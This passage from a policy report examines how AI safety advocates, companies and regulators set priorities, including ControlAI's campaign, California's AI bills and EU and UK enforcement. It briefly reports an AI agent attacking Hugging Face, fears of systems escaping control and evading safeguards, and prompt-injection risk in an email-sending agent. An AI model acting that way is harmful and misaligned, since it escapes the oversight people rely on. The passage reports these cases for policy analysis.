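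The institutions founded in the narrow phase have outlasted the narrow agenda. The UK's institute still tests advanced models, although in February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute and said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Switzerland is due to host the next summit in 2027.

### ControlAI's single request

ControlAI, a campaign group active mainly in the UK and North America, deliberately narrowed its work. It was founded in October 2023 and ran three campaigns in quick succession, including one against deepfakes. Since the end of 2024 it has worked only on the risk of human extinction from superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. In *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget*, Miotti, Amadori and Alfour argue that vague unease about AI produces weak, unfocused policies. They consider it a failure if ControlAI's staff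 spend time promoting concerns about job loss or autonomous weapons.

Staff brief lawmakers individually and ask each one to sign a short statement. The statement calls superintelligence a threat to national and global security and asks the UK to introduce binding rules for the most powerful AI systems. The group counts signatures, and later began also counting public declarations about extinction risk by lawmakers it had briefed. Miotti and colleagues say that even a recent graduate can tell from such clear numbers whether the work is succeeding.

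*How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* (lgonza) reports that about three staff held more than 160 meetings between December 2024 and May 2026, and that 125 lawmakers signed in support of the campaign. Nearly half of those who had not already supported it signed after a meeting. Two House of Lords debates followed, along with a proposed amendment that would let ministers order AI systems to be shut down in an emergency. The assessment was written by members of a group that some ControlAI staff founded, and it discloses this conflict of interest.

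They rank the campaign among the fastest and most resource-efficient in recent British politics, after comparing it with eight others. Their own figures allow a rough check, by dividing signatures by the years of work that parliamentary staff put in:

| Campaign | Lawmakers | Duration | Parliamentary staff | Signatures per staff-year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | 125 | 16 months | About 3 | About 31 |
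| Zero Hour (climate and nature) | 246 | 5.5 years | 1 to 2 | 22 to 45 |
| People's Pledge (EU referendum) | 87 | 12 months | 3 to 5 | 17 to 29 |

On this measure ControlAI did well, but not clearly better than Zero Hour. The totals also count different people. ControlAI's 125 include 32 members of the devolved legislatures, and only about half of the other 93 sit in the House of Commons. That is around 46 MPs in 16 months, compared with 87 in a year for the People's Pledge. But both other campaigns started with a much more familiar issue, and the People's Pledge had well-connected leaders, while ControlAI began with no parliamentary contacts.

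ControlAI's *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* describes how the group moved from raising awareness to making the case for a ban. This was a harder test of lawmakers' support than asking for signatures, which commit them to little. On 8 September 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill that ControlAI had drafted, which would make developing superintelligence a crime, restrict some of the work leading up to it, and oblige the government to seek a global ban. More than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, wrote to the prime minister in support, but the government said the bill was not the right approach (Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). Parliament scheduled the bill's second reading for 13 November. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* notes that bills from individual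 MPs very rarely become law, because they get little parliamentary time and usually lack government support.

ControlAI's focus on backbenchers may explain some of the gap between its support and its results. Official records from late 2024 to the end of 2025 show at least 530 ministerial meetings on AI with industry and its allies, and about one with ControlAI. In Britain, a campaign can win over many MPs without reaching the people who decide what the government will support.

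Events outside the campaign probably helped as well. *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* (Ahmed, 2026) describes the alarm over the OpenAI agent that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, and *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) links the bills in both countries to fears of systems escaping human control. ControlAI had its first 125 signatures by May, before the attack, but the attack may well have made the September bill easier to support. In the US, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar also proposed a ban in September, with prison sentences of up to 20 years (Global News, *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed in U.S. as rogue agent concerns ramp up*, 2026). Pinsent Masons thought the US proposal was unlikely to advance in a Republican Congress.

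Miotti and colleagues estimate that $50 million a year would give ControlAI about a 10% chance of securing an international ban, and $500 million about 30%. At those odds, each percentage point would cost $5 million a year for the first $50 million and $22.5 million a year for the next $450 million. They acknowledge that these probabilities come mostly from gut feeling. A reader of the forum version, *$50 million a year for a 10% chance to ban ASI*, asked whether the group had any record of accurate forecasts. The 125 signatures show that ControlAI can persuade lawmakers to sign a statement, which is some evidence of skill but very little evidence about whether the US and China would accept a ban.

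### The Center for AI Policy

The Center for AI Policy was also fairly narrow, working on catastrophic risks and lobbying only the US Congress. But its model bill was broad. It combined compulsory audits of advanced models, a government office that could block their release, liability rules, monitoring of AI chips and emergency powers. The staff also held panels on subjects such as AI and music or education, mainly to meet congressional staff who would not otherwise have heard of the Center.

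Green-Lowe, director of the Center for AI Policy, reported 406 congressional meetings in under two years, with an average of about six full-time staff. Three congressional offices accepted the Center's edits to their bills, but none of those bills passed, in a session when Congress passed very little. In 2025 the Center needed about $1.6 million a year and had roughly $150,000 left. Eight funders had turned it down. According to its website, the Center stopped most of its work in June 2025 for lack of money and laid off most of its staff.

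ControlAI and the Center sought different things, so their results don't show whether a simple request works better than a broad package. A member of the House of Lords can sign a statement at little political risk, while a member of Congress who sponsors a licensing bill takes on some of the richest companies in the world. The Center also had problems unrelated to its breadth. A former staff member wrote that it had hired too quickly, that some people did not suit their roles, and that colleagues disagreed about how to pursue the mission. Green-Lowe blamed funders' preferences and an unexplained loss of reputation among them.

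The comparison gives better evidence about funding than about focus. ControlAI can show donors a number that rises every month. The most useful thing the Center built may have been trust among congressional staff, who might call for advice after a disaster. That trust is hard to measure and is no use if the organisation closes before the disaster happens. A group with a strategy like the Center's probably needs either early results that donors can see or a funder willing to support it for several years without them.

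### California's second attempt

California offers a cleaner comparison because the same state senator, Scott Wiener, tried twice within two years to regulate the same risk. His first bill, SB 1047, passed the legislature in August 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it the next month. Newsom signed the second, SB 53, in September 2025.

| | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | More than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in training costs | More than 10²⁶ operations, with most duties only for developers with over $500 million in revenue |
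| Main duty | Take reasonable care to prevent critical harm | Publish a safety framework and follow it |
| Shutdown | Developers must be able to shut a model down fully | No requirement |
| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | No requirement |
| Serious incidents | Report within 72 hours | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Penalties | Linked to the cost of training the model | Up to $1 million per violation |

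The table's rows on incident reporting and compulsory audits are especially relevant to the five-person organisation. Experts in the GovAI survey had rated audits slightly higher, but incident reporting survived in a weaker form and compulsory audits did not, so expert approval was little help to campaigners in predicting which measure a governor would sign.

The most visible drawback was a year's delay and a second round of negotiation, but California got a law that took effect in January 2026. It is less clear how much safety the law adds, because several large developers already published frameworks of the kind it requires. Its main contribution may be that companies now face legal risk if they quietly abandon their frameworks.

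Narrowing the bill removed some objections, but not the main one in Newsom's veto message. He had criticised SB 1047 for focusing on the largest models when smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and SB 53 also focuses on large models. Other changes probably mattered too. After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts for recommendations, and their June 2025 report supported greater transparency. By then, the EU's Code of Practice also called for similar documents from developers, which reduced the extra cost of complying in California. Anthropic endorsed SB 53.

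The failed first bill may have helped by making legislators familiar with the subject and making a transparency law look moderate by comparison. If so, a campaign that had asked for SB 53 from the start might have ended up with something weaker. One state's experience cannot settle this, but New York followed a similar course. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's law.

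### Federal preemption

Congress can pass laws that override state laws, which is known as federal preemption. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI regulation for ten years. AI policy groups had not chosen this issue, but they could hardly ignore it. A group that had spread its work across ten states to reduce its risk could still have lost all ten laws, because the bill applied to every state.

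The opposition was unusually broad, including 40 state attorneys general, Republican governors, children's safety campaigners, musicians worried about imitations of their voices, and people concerned about catastrophic risks. They disagreed about which AI laws they wanted, but all wanted states to remain free to pass some. On 1 July, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the clause.

The issue was less one-sided than that margin suggests. Many senators had been open to a compromise, and a shorter moratorium was under discussion until a deal between two Republican senators collapsed the day before. The result still fits the lobbying study well. Supporters of preemption had money and the White House on their side, but they had to change existing policy, while opponents only had to block the change.

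Opponents of federal preemption of state AI laws also had to keep fighting it. Republican leaders tried to add preemption to the annual defence bill in late 2025 and gave up in December. Days later, President Trump signed an executive order that directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened some states' broadband funding. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, but it can make legislators more cautious about passing one. In March 2026, the White House again asked Congress to override state rules.

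Spending on the dispute grew as it moved into elections. Investors and technology executives opposed to state regulation launched a political fund, Leading the Future, in August 2025 with more than $100 million. Public First Action, a rival group that favours safeguards, had raised over $80 million by the end of June 2026, including $20 million in ten days (Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026)). Its organisers attributed the surge to a backlash against the other side's spending. If the lobbying study's findings apply here, much of this spending may cancel out, though neither side can safely stop first.

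The main lesson for a small organisation is to keep some time free for defensive work, because that work cannot wait until a current campaign is finished. Successful defensive work leaves the law unchanged, so a funder who counts only new laws would conclude that the groups that helped defeat the moratorium achieved nothing in the summer of 2025.

### Whether one worry crowds out another

People who work on present harms, such as biased hiring tools, have long suspected that talk of extinction draws attention away from those harms. An essay in The Wire asked why the people who profit from AI were leading the calls to focus on existential risk, and suggested that warning of a hypothetical threat requires far less sacrifice from them than dealing with the harm AI already causes. It is easy to test whether such warnings distract other people, but harder to test companies' motives for giving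 them.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online survey experiments with 10,800 people in the US and UK. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its present harms or emphasised its benefits, then rated how worried they were about various consequences of AI. Those who read about catastrophe became more worried about it, but no less worried about present harms. In every group, people worried more about present harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses than about catastrophe.

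This is good evidence against one version of the claim, because random assignment rules out existing differences between the groups' views. The essay *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* goes further, arguing that people should generally assume claims of distraction are false. Hoes was more careful, telling the University of Zurich that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems.

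The experiments measured worry, and people can worry more about one risk without worrying less about another. But a committee that spends its only AI hearing of the spring on superintelligence cannot use that hearing for hiring software, even if all its members worry about both. Reading a few headlines also differs from following years of news coverage. To find out whether budgets and legislative time shift, researchers would have to track hearings, bills, grants and staff as attention to extinction risk rose, and compare them with what would have happened otherwise.

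The evidence on institutions is mixed. The US state committees often discussed discrimination but never misalignment, so talk of extinction had evidently not displaced discussion of present harms there. The first summit concentrated on advanced models, but the series soon took in other topics. When the UK institute ruled out work on bias, its new focus was security and crime, which suggests that changing politics influenced the decision more than fear of extinction did. The trade-off is clearer within a single organisation. ControlAI stopped campaigning against deepfakes to work on superintelligence, so a donor who cared mainly about deepfakes lost an ally.

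Focusing on present harms may also win more public support. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that messages about existential risk have not produced lasting mobilisation, while people become more concerned when they hear about AI's effects on jobs, relationships and mental health. This only partly conflicts with ControlAI's experience, because a half-hour private briefing for a legislator is very different from an advertisement. A group that needs thousands of volunteers might reasonably talk about jobs in public while asking legislators for rules on advanced models. Miotti and colleagues would object that supporters recruited this way may settle for a law on jobs.

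### Agreeing on policies without agreeing on reasons

In 2021 the researchers Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas proposed a way for the two camps to work together. They argued that experts have more influence when they present a united front, and that policymakers may treat a divided community as just another set of competing interest groups. They cited nanotechnology as a warning, because a public quarrel between two prominent scientists in 2003 left the field with a reputation for division. They contrasted this case with the biologists who agreed on standards for genetic engineering at Asilomar in 1975, and with the scientists whose shared position on missile defence helped bring about the 1972 treaty limiting it.

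Stix and Maas base their proposal on the incompletely theorised agreement, a concept from constitutional law in which people support the same rule for different reasons and leave the deeper dispute unresolved. They think this suits cases where the practical problem is urgent and the dispute is unlikely to end soon. For example, someone worried about elections and someone worried about humanity's long-term ability to govern itself could both support measures against AI-generated disinformation. They suggest similar agreements on military AI, norms for publishing research that others could misuse, and limits to manipulation and surveillance.

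They concede that such agreements have weaknesses. An agreement may break down when AI changes and the parties discover they wanted different things. It may end a debate that would have led both sides to a better policy. It may produce only a vague principle, such as "responsible AI", which postpones the argument and changes nothing. They therefore recommend agreements on specific measures, such as a certification scheme with named safety tests.

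The historical evidence is thin, because three cases chosen to illustrate an argument cannot show how often unity helps, and the missile treaty also served both superpowers' interests. Miotti and colleagues draw the opposite lesson from environmentalism, which they think became less effective by welcoming anyone with warm feelings about nature. They think a coalition on superintelligence needs members who agree on the reason for its demand as well as the demand itself, because only those members will resist a weak compromise.

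ControlAI's own coalition does not fully meet that standard. Luciana Berger, the member of the House of Lords who leads its campaign for recognition of the threat, told Ahmed that success would also mean serious investment in British AI capabilities. Someone who wants a stronger national AI industry and someone who fears all advanced AI can sign the same statement, but they might disagree about a bill restricting British laboratories.

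The idea worked in the preemption fight under the easiest conditions, since everyone could agree to delete one clause. Agreeing on a new law is harder because somebody has to write the definitions. If the five-person organisation sought partners for its incident-reporting law, groups worried about discrimination would want "serious incident" to include a wrongly refused benefit, while groups worried about catastrophe would want it to include a model that evades its safeguards. A law could cover both, but the authority might then receive thousands of benefit complaints for every report of a model evading its safeguards, and the partners would have to agree on which its staff should read first.

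## What decides priorities inside companies and public bodies

The authority in that example would have to sort thousands of reports with limited staff. Companies and public bodies already sort AI systems in a similar way. Their choices depend partly on how much harm a system could do, but also on launch dates, legal duties and the organisation's purpose.

### How responsible AI work loses to product work

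Many large companies have a responsible AI team to find and reduce harms from their own AI systems. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies, published between 2019 and August 2025, of people who do this work or build AI products. More than 120 of the studies, about three quarters, mention that companies often give this work a lower priority than the rest of AI development.

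That figure counts studies, and the share of companies could be different. About two thirds of the studies relied on interviews, often with people who have reasons to call their own work underfunded. Only nine studies included participants from Asia, and most of the studies did not look specifically at generative AI. Five of the nine reviewers work at Microsoft Research, though that would more likely bias them toward a flattering picture of the industry than a gloomy one. The complaint recurs from 2019 to 2025 across many kinds of company, so it is probably accurate for the large Western firms that most of the studies covered.

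Senior managers tend to give new posts to product development, and they want their engineers to build models rather than test them for bias. Product teams then set the timetable and the budget, and the people who check for unfairness or privacy problems have to work within them. Deng and colleagues found that short deadlines often led to superficial evaluations by people who said they could have gone deeper with more time. In two studies, teams wanted outside experts to help evaluate a model but could not pay them or fit their schedules. Documentation turned into form-filling. Some staff burned out, and others chose projects with better resources. Start-ups had the most trouble, since many were trying to survive and had no responsible AI team.

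Lack of time also affects which harms a team can find. Most available tools test a model's outputs, so a team with one week will probably run those tests and not examine the choice of training data. Some practitioners ran every fairness measure in a toolkit without knowing which ones suited their case. Others tried to remove bias by deleting the column for people's sex, which does little if it can still be inferred from the remaining data. The company may still record such work as a completed fairness review.

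Wang, Datta and Dickerson (2024), in *Strategies for Increasing Corporate Responsible AI Prioritization*, interviewed 16 people at 13 companies in the summer of 2023. They found that companies rarely oppose responsible AI work, but neglect it when it competes with other demands. A participant in finance explained why reviewers cannot simply start earlier. The company had thousands of teams working on thousands of models, and about 80% never got past the trial stage. Reviewing every model from the start would spend most of the reviewers' time on models nobody would use. But if reviewers wait until just before launch, the product team believes it has finished and sees further work as a delay.

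One company's compromise was to postpone a launch by a fixed number of weeks, during which the product team had to show that it was working on the problem. Teams accepted this because they knew when the delay would end, but the product launches on the agreed date even if the problem hasn't been fixed.

### Which arguments win resources

In the studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed, practitioners mostly used four arguments to get more support for their work: regulation requires it or soon will, customers want it, it protects profits and reputation in the long run, and it will take little effort.

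All 16 interviewees named the fear of bad press as a motive, and nearly all named legal compliance. Six found it useful to keep a list of other companies' public failures to show to reluctant managers. One pointed out that even a weak lawsuit can frighten a company, because the court may make it hand over embarrassing documents. Several companies in the larger review set up internal policies and paid for staff because they expected new regulation.

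Fear of criticism can also hold companies back. One company was doing responsible AI work but would not talk about it or do anything visible, in case a journalist found fault with it. Legal uncertainty caused similar problems. A team cannot easily measure whether a system treats women worse than men without data on gender, which the law may restrict it from collecting. One interviewee's solution was to record people's pronouns instead.

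Customers mattered most in fields such as banking and health care, where losing their trust is expensive. Some smaller companies also saw responsible AI as a way to stand out, since they could not afford to compete with larger rivals on computing power. Chance and personality also mattered. One chief executive took up the subject after attending an academic conference on it.

A small team can probably argue most easily for work that takes little effort. One team made a fairness improvement while the company was moving its product to new hardware anyway. Another offered less compliance paperwork to product teams that dealt with responsible AI concerns. But a team that always relies on this argument will choose problems by how easy they are to fix. One interviewee who described this approach regretted that it would never lead to radical change.

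All of these arguments except low effort appeal to risks to the company, which can differ greatly from the harm to other people. A participant in manufacturing said that privacy and fairness got "lots of great traction", while accountability, transparency and effects on workers were murkier. If a product slowly makes thousands of jobs worse, there may be no headline, fine or lost customer to show a manager. Deng and colleagues add that practitioners in many studies thought profit-based arguments were more likely to produce surface compliance than real change.

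The interviews cannot show how well each argument works, because participants described what they believed had succeeded and nobody compared similar companies that had heard different arguments. Wang and colleagues also found participants partly through personal contacts, and two of the three researchers worked for a company in the field. Still, the findings are useful to outsiders. If the five-person organisation won its incident-reporting law, responsible AI staff could cite both a legal duty and the prospect of publicity, the two motives interviewees mentioned most.

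### What practitioners say they value

In four of the 161 studies, practitioners reported which responsible AI values they put first. Privacy came top in all four, but the results had little else in common. Fairness and transparency were among the higher priorities in surveys from 2022 and 2023, but ranked below reliability, safety, accountability and accessibility in two from 2024 and 2025. The surveys covered different groups in different settings, so this does not show that practitioners stopped caring about fairness.

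The law probably explains much of the agreement on privacy. Privacy rules such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation were in force years before most rules on AI, and companies had already trained staff and written procedures for them. None of the MIT panel's five most severe risks is mainly about privacy. A company that let its staff vote on priorities might therefore get a list of the subjects that the law already covers.

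Practitioners also differ from the people who use their products. In the 2022 survey, the American public gave more weight than practitioners did to privacy, transparency and accountability, while practitioners were more inclined to put fairness ahead of a system's performance. A 2023 study found that American practitioners worried about data analysis reinforcing racial and gender inequality, while Chinese practitioners were more likely to see it as a way to narrow income gaps between regions. Deng and colleagues found that even the values practitioners agreed on often had little influence on their daily work.

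### From inventory to full review

A company with hundreds of AI systems cannot examine all of them closely. A typical intake process has four steps:

1. **Inventory.** Each department lists the AI systems it uses, builds or plans to buy.
2. **Questionnaire.** The person responsible for a system answers a few questions about its purpose, its data and the people it affects.
3. **Sorting.** Systems whose answers suggest little risk get automatic approval.
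4. **Full review.** Specialists examine the rest and can approve them, ask for changes or refuse.

The consultancy BCG recommends such a process to chief executives who complain that risk management is slow. In its example, a department submits 20 proposed uses and gets 18 approved automatically, which should make the department more willing to accept close review of the other two. The figures are illustrative, and BCG has an interest in selling companies the system.

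Microsoft runs this process on a large scale. According to its *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, staff must notify the company's Office of Responsible AI of any "sensitive use", meaning one that could significantly affect people or society, for instance by affecting life opportunities, physical safety or human rights. The *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* counts more than 450 reviews of sensitive uses between July 2025 and June 2026, and nearly 2,500 reviews of generative AI products and features before release. Over 250 working days, that is almost two sensitive uses and about ten products or features a day. These figures do not show how often a review changed or stopped anything.

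One sensitive use was Copilot Cowork, an agent that can send emails and manage a user's calendar. It qualified because it acts for the user instead of only answering questions. Reviewers worried that an attacker could hide instructions in material the agent reads, among other risks. The product team tested for this and made the agent ask before it sends or changes anything, unless the user has already given permission. Microsoft released it to a limited group in March 2026 and more widely in June.

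### Where intake goes wrong

A system missing from the inventory never reaches the questionnaire. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an audit by the US Congress's watchdog, found that the IRS, the federal tax agency, listed 126 active uses of AI in June 2025, up from 10 in August 2022. The list left out several AI tools that the agency had contracted for to help build criminal cases, which are among the uses a reviewer would most want to see. The IRS added eleven entries a year or more after work on them began. It started work on a system for spotting possible insider threats in November 2022 but did not list it until June 2025. It also removed some entries after finding that they were not AI.

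Some of the delays had ordinary causes. Federal rules required agencies to list even simple statistical models in 2023 but not in 2024, and it took time to tell every department about the change. The IRS was also losing people who could have helped, including 63 employees in one research group who worked on AI full-time or part-time. The Small Business Administration published no inventory for 2021 to 2024, although the law required one, and released its first in March 2026 (MeriTalk's *SBA Falls Short on Mandated AI Disclosure, GAO Warns*).

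The questionnaire is the next source of error. In *Self-Service or Not?*, Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner (2026) asked 78 employees of a large company to classify their own AI systems under the EU AI Act with an online tool. The researchers watched the first 11, whose systems included software for detecting fights on train cameras, while the other 67 worked alone.

Many of the problems came from the law's vocabulary. Participants were unsure what counted as an "AI system" or a "safety component", and the Act defines the latter differently from the EU's machinery rules. An engineer who knows the machinery definition could give a wrong answer without noticing. Participants also had to say whether any of 20 other EU laws required an outside body to check the product, which few engineers could be expected to know. On the question about banned practices, several people misclassified their system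 because they considered how someone might misuse it instead of its intended purpose. People whose systems had many functions or were still in development often struggled too.

Of the 67 participants who worked alone, 21 reported difficulty with particular questions. Participants rated access to an expert as the most helpful kind of support, but only six of the 67 opened the expert's contact details. The study did not compare participants' answers with a correct classification for every system, so it gives no error rate.

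Questionnaires that rely on short answers also leave out context that a reviewer might need. *Is This Not Enough?* (2026) looked at the form Canada's immigration department completed for software that sorts visa applications. Only nine of its 65 questions about risk asked for a long written answer, so the form revealed little about how officials used the software or whom it affected.

Even a fairly accurate questionnaire can go wrong when there are too few reviewers. Suppose a company has 1,000 systems, of which 50 are truly high-risk. The questionnaire sends 90% of those 50 to full review, along with 10% of the other 950. That makes 140 reviews, but the reviewers can do only 70 a year. The company therefore raises the score a system needs before it goes to review:

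| | Original threshold | Raised threshold |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk systems reviewed | 45 | 35 |
| Low-risk systems reviewed | 95 | 35 |
| Total reviews | 140 | 70 |
| High-risk systems approved automatically | 5 | 15 |

Reviewers can now handle the workload, but the company automatically approves three times as many dangerous systems as before. Its managers may not realise this, because nobody looks at those systems again. The company could have reviewers check a random sample of the automatic approvals, but if they looked at only 20 of the 930, they would have a 28% chance of picking at least one of the 15 approved by mistake. With 100 the chance would be about 82%, but reviewers can't do 100 full reviews in a year. Quick checks would be more realistic, especially if reviewers focused on departments that have never reported a high-risk system.

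Approval can also go out of date. A chatbot that drafts replies may deserve a low risk rating until someone lets it send them, remember customers and open their files. Microsoft notes that an agent's risk increasingly depends on its permissions and the other tools it works with, and that one-off assessments are less effective for agents. A company can partly address this by requiring a new questionnaire whenever a system gains new powers or access to new data.

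### How an organisation's purpose affects what people notice

Organisations devoted to a good cause also neglect concerns, so commercial pressure cannot be the whole explanation. Do-Ngoc and Carmel (2026), in *Beyond the principle-practice gap*, interviewed 14 people from law enforcement, business, research and survivor support who design or govern AI systems used against human trafficking. All broadly wanted to reduce exploitation, yet they disagreed sharply about what a responsible system should do.

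Two interviewees, for example, treated privacy differently. A victim's digital trail could expose them to an abuser or lead investigators to them. One interviewee's organisation runs a chatbot for people who may be victims of exploitation. It assumes that an abuser may be looking over the user's shoulder, so the chatbot has no user accounts, does not record internet addresses, resets after two hours without activity and has a quick-exit button. The other interviewee searches the dark web for evidence of trafficking and wants to combine as much data as possible. This person cared about privacy rules only for protecting data already collected, and thought that putting data protection above all else hindered the cause.

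Do-Ngoc and Carmel describe four points at which a concern can disappear. People may fail to notice it, as with one investigator who had little to say when asked whether demographic data could lead to racial profiling. Or they may notice it but decide that something else matters more. An interviewee who sells software for monitoring supply chains said that most companies acted because of investor pressure and that revenue had to come first. In a research team, by contrast, frontline staff wanted to store photographs in a screening tool for workers, but the developers refused because of the risk to the workers.

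People may also think a concern is important but lack the means to act on it. A researcher on a fellowship wanted to spend time with the people a forced-labour tool would affect, but had neither the money nor the contacts. Others passed responsibility on. A developer thought ethics was a matter for whoever used the technology, and the dark-web investigator left the final decision to the courts. Finally, a good design may never reach its users or not last. One interviewee had seen organisations abandon tools after the staff responsible for them left.

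A manager can use these four points to choose a remedy. If staff do not notice profiling, it may help to involve people from the groups it would affect. If they notice it but other aims always take priority, someone should write down who made that choice and why. Training does not help a researcher who already sees the problem but has no budget. Mandate also matters, as when a researcher at an international organisation could refuse to give victims' data to the police because the unit's official task was protection.

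The study's method is better suited to this kind of explanation than to estimating how common the problems are. Do-Ngoc and Carmel relied on people's accounts of their own work and did not observe it. They interviewed no survivors or exploited workers, and 14 people in very different jobs cannot represent their professions. Priorities also depend on more than purpose. Another interviewee who built tools for police and border agencies thought that human rights fully justified limits on identifying individuals. The interviewee had also worked in academia, and the researchers suggest that people who have worked in more than one setting are more likely to question their organisation's assumptions.

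### Risk-based regulation and small harms

Public bodies that enforce AI rules face the same shortage of reviewers on a larger scale. Many use risk-based regulation, which means they give most of their attention to the firms or products that could do the most harm.

The EU AI Act sorts AI systems by risk. It bans a few practices, such as social scoring, sets strict duties for high-risk systems, and requires chatbots and some other systems to meet transparency rules. Everything else counts as minimal risk, for which the Act only encourages voluntary codes, as *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) explains. Legislators and the European Commission defined these categories by type of use, so two systems with the same purpose can start in the same category even if one is much more dangerous. A company can also judge for itself that a system on the high-risk list does only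 a narrow procedural task and should not count as high-risk, unless the system profiles people.

This approach is known to neglect many small risks that add up to a large one. Suppose that a high-risk system for credit decisions does €2 million of harm a year, while 10,000 low-risk tools together do €5 million, or €500 each. An inspection costs €5,000 and halves the harm done by the system inspected. Inspecting the credit system therefore prevents €1 million of harm, while inspecting one of the small tools prevents only €250, a twentieth of what the inspection costs. The regulator is right to leave each small tool alone, but the €5 million of harm they do together continues.

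Inspecting more of the small tools one by one would not help. But suppose 6,000 of them run on the same supplier's software, and the supplier can correct the fault for everyone. Inspecting the supplier once would then prevent €1.5 million of harm, more than inspecting the credit system would. Shared causes are likely in AI, since many products depend on a few models. To find them, a regulator has to group complaints by what went wrong instead of by company, and keep some staff free to investigate patterns among complaints too minor to pursue individually. This is hard to defend when staff are scarce, because people will probably blame a regulator more for one disaster than for thousands of minor losses. Companies face the same problem, since the 18 automatic approvals in BCG's example could each do little harm but considerable damage together.

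### What the EU and UK authorities chose

The AI Act's timetable set much of the early agenda of the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. The bans applied from February 2025 and the duties for general-purpose models from August 2025, but the Commission could not fine the developers of those models until August 2026. The office therefore spent much of 2025 on guidance and the Code of Practice. In February 2025, the Commission published guidelines on the meaning of "AI system", which cleared up some of the confusion that Schnitzer and colleagues had observed. The guidelines also excluded some systems for their "limited capacity" to analyse patterns, but did not define that term.

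When the Commission set up the office in 2024, it planned for more than 140 staff, and in 2025 it put the number at over 125. Some of them promote AI research and investment, so fewer supervise developers. The office decided to check signatories of the Code mainly on whether they follow it, and warned that non-signatories might get more requests for information. This saves time because signatories have already agreed on what evidence to provide. But a company that refuses to sign, as Meta did, can attract attention even if its models are no more dangerous than others.

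A scandal can quickly change priorities. In January 2026 the European Commission opened an investigation into the social network X, partly in response to public alarm after the network's chatbot, Grok, produced sexualised images of real people. The Commission could not yet enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, so it used the Digital Services Act, a law on online platforms that already gave it strong powers.

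National authorities are responsible for most other AI systems. Member states had to name them by August 2025, but many missed the deadline. The Act requires states to give these bodies adequate money and staff but sets no minimum. Spain created a new agency, Italy gave the main tasks to its existing digital and cybersecurity agencies, and Ireland divided them among 15 bodies. Existing regulators know their sectors, but they also have older duties to keep up. If the pattern in the anti-trafficking interviews holds here, a cybersecurity agency and a consumer authority may notice different problems in the same system.

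Changes to the timetable made planning harder. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the main duties for high-risk systems from August 2026 to as late as December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products. For months, authorities did not know which date to recruit for. The proposal also made it harder to use regulation to argue for compliance work inside companies, since a manager who expects a deadline to move has less reason to pay for the work now.

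The UK AI Security Institute tests advanced models and advises the government, but ministers set it up without the power to fine companies or demand access to their models. By 2025 it had more than 100 technical staff and a budget of about £66 million a year, and by that December it had tested over 30 models. It concentrates on severe risks, such as help with chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of human control and weaknesses in models' safeguards.

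The change of name and mandate in February 2025 left the core of this programme largely unchanged. The institute dropped bias and freedom of speech, and it set up a team with the interior ministry to study criminal uses of AI, such as fraud and child abuse images. It continued to study persuasion and people's emotional reliance on chatbots. In July 2025 it launched a £15 million fund for research on keeping AI systems under control, and the fund had grown to £27 million by February 2026. The institute can choose its research subjects fairly freely, but it needs developers' cooperation to test a model before release. If a developer refuses, the institute has to wait until the model is public, however dangerous it may be.

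## Fixed procedure or craft skill

Regulators, testing institutes, companies and campaign groups can set priorities by following a written procedure or by relying on the judgment of experienced staff. When choosing between them, it helps to ask whether two competent people with the same facts and procedure would set the same priorities, and whether those priorities would be good.

Consistency and accuracy are separate tests of a way of setting priorities. It is consistent if different people, or the same person on different days, reach the same answer. It is accurate if the problems it ranks highest are the ones where work would prevent the most harm. A rule that ranks risks alphabetically is perfectly consistent but useless. However, if one assessor ranks a risk first and another ranks it fourth, at least one of them is wrong, so people who disagree can't all be accurate. Consistency is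 also much easier to measure, because two assessors can compare their rankings in an afternoon, whereas measuring accuracy requires a record of what happened later.

### How closely assessors agree

Assessors of AI risk agree fairly well when a rubric tells them what to look for, and less well when they have to interpret more. In *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (2026), four raters sorted 87 requirements for high-risk systems in the EU AI Act into three kinds. Their kappa, a common measure of agreement, was 0.69:

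kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A kappa of 0 means that raters agree no more often than they would by chance, and 1 means that they always agree. Given how many requirements ended up in each group, raters would agree about 36% of the time by chance, so a kappa of 0.69 means that they agreed roughly 80% of the time. They agreed most about duties to keep documents and least about requirements that called for knowledge of how AI systems go wrong.

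*A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026) describes a similar pattern. Two assessors made 30 ratings of security controls on a scale from 0 to 3. They gave the same score in 18 cases and differed by one level in 11. Many of the disagreements were about safeguards that were described in a document but that the assessors could not confirm with separate evidence, such as a vulnerability scan that nothing forced developers to run. The team settled ambiguous cases by giving the lower score. This fixed rule should make later ratings more consistent, though it penalises developers who run the scans but keep poor records.

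Worked examples may help too. When Schnitzer and colleagues asked employees to classify AI systems under the Act, the employees opened a set of correctly classified systems, with reasons for each step, more often than any other help.

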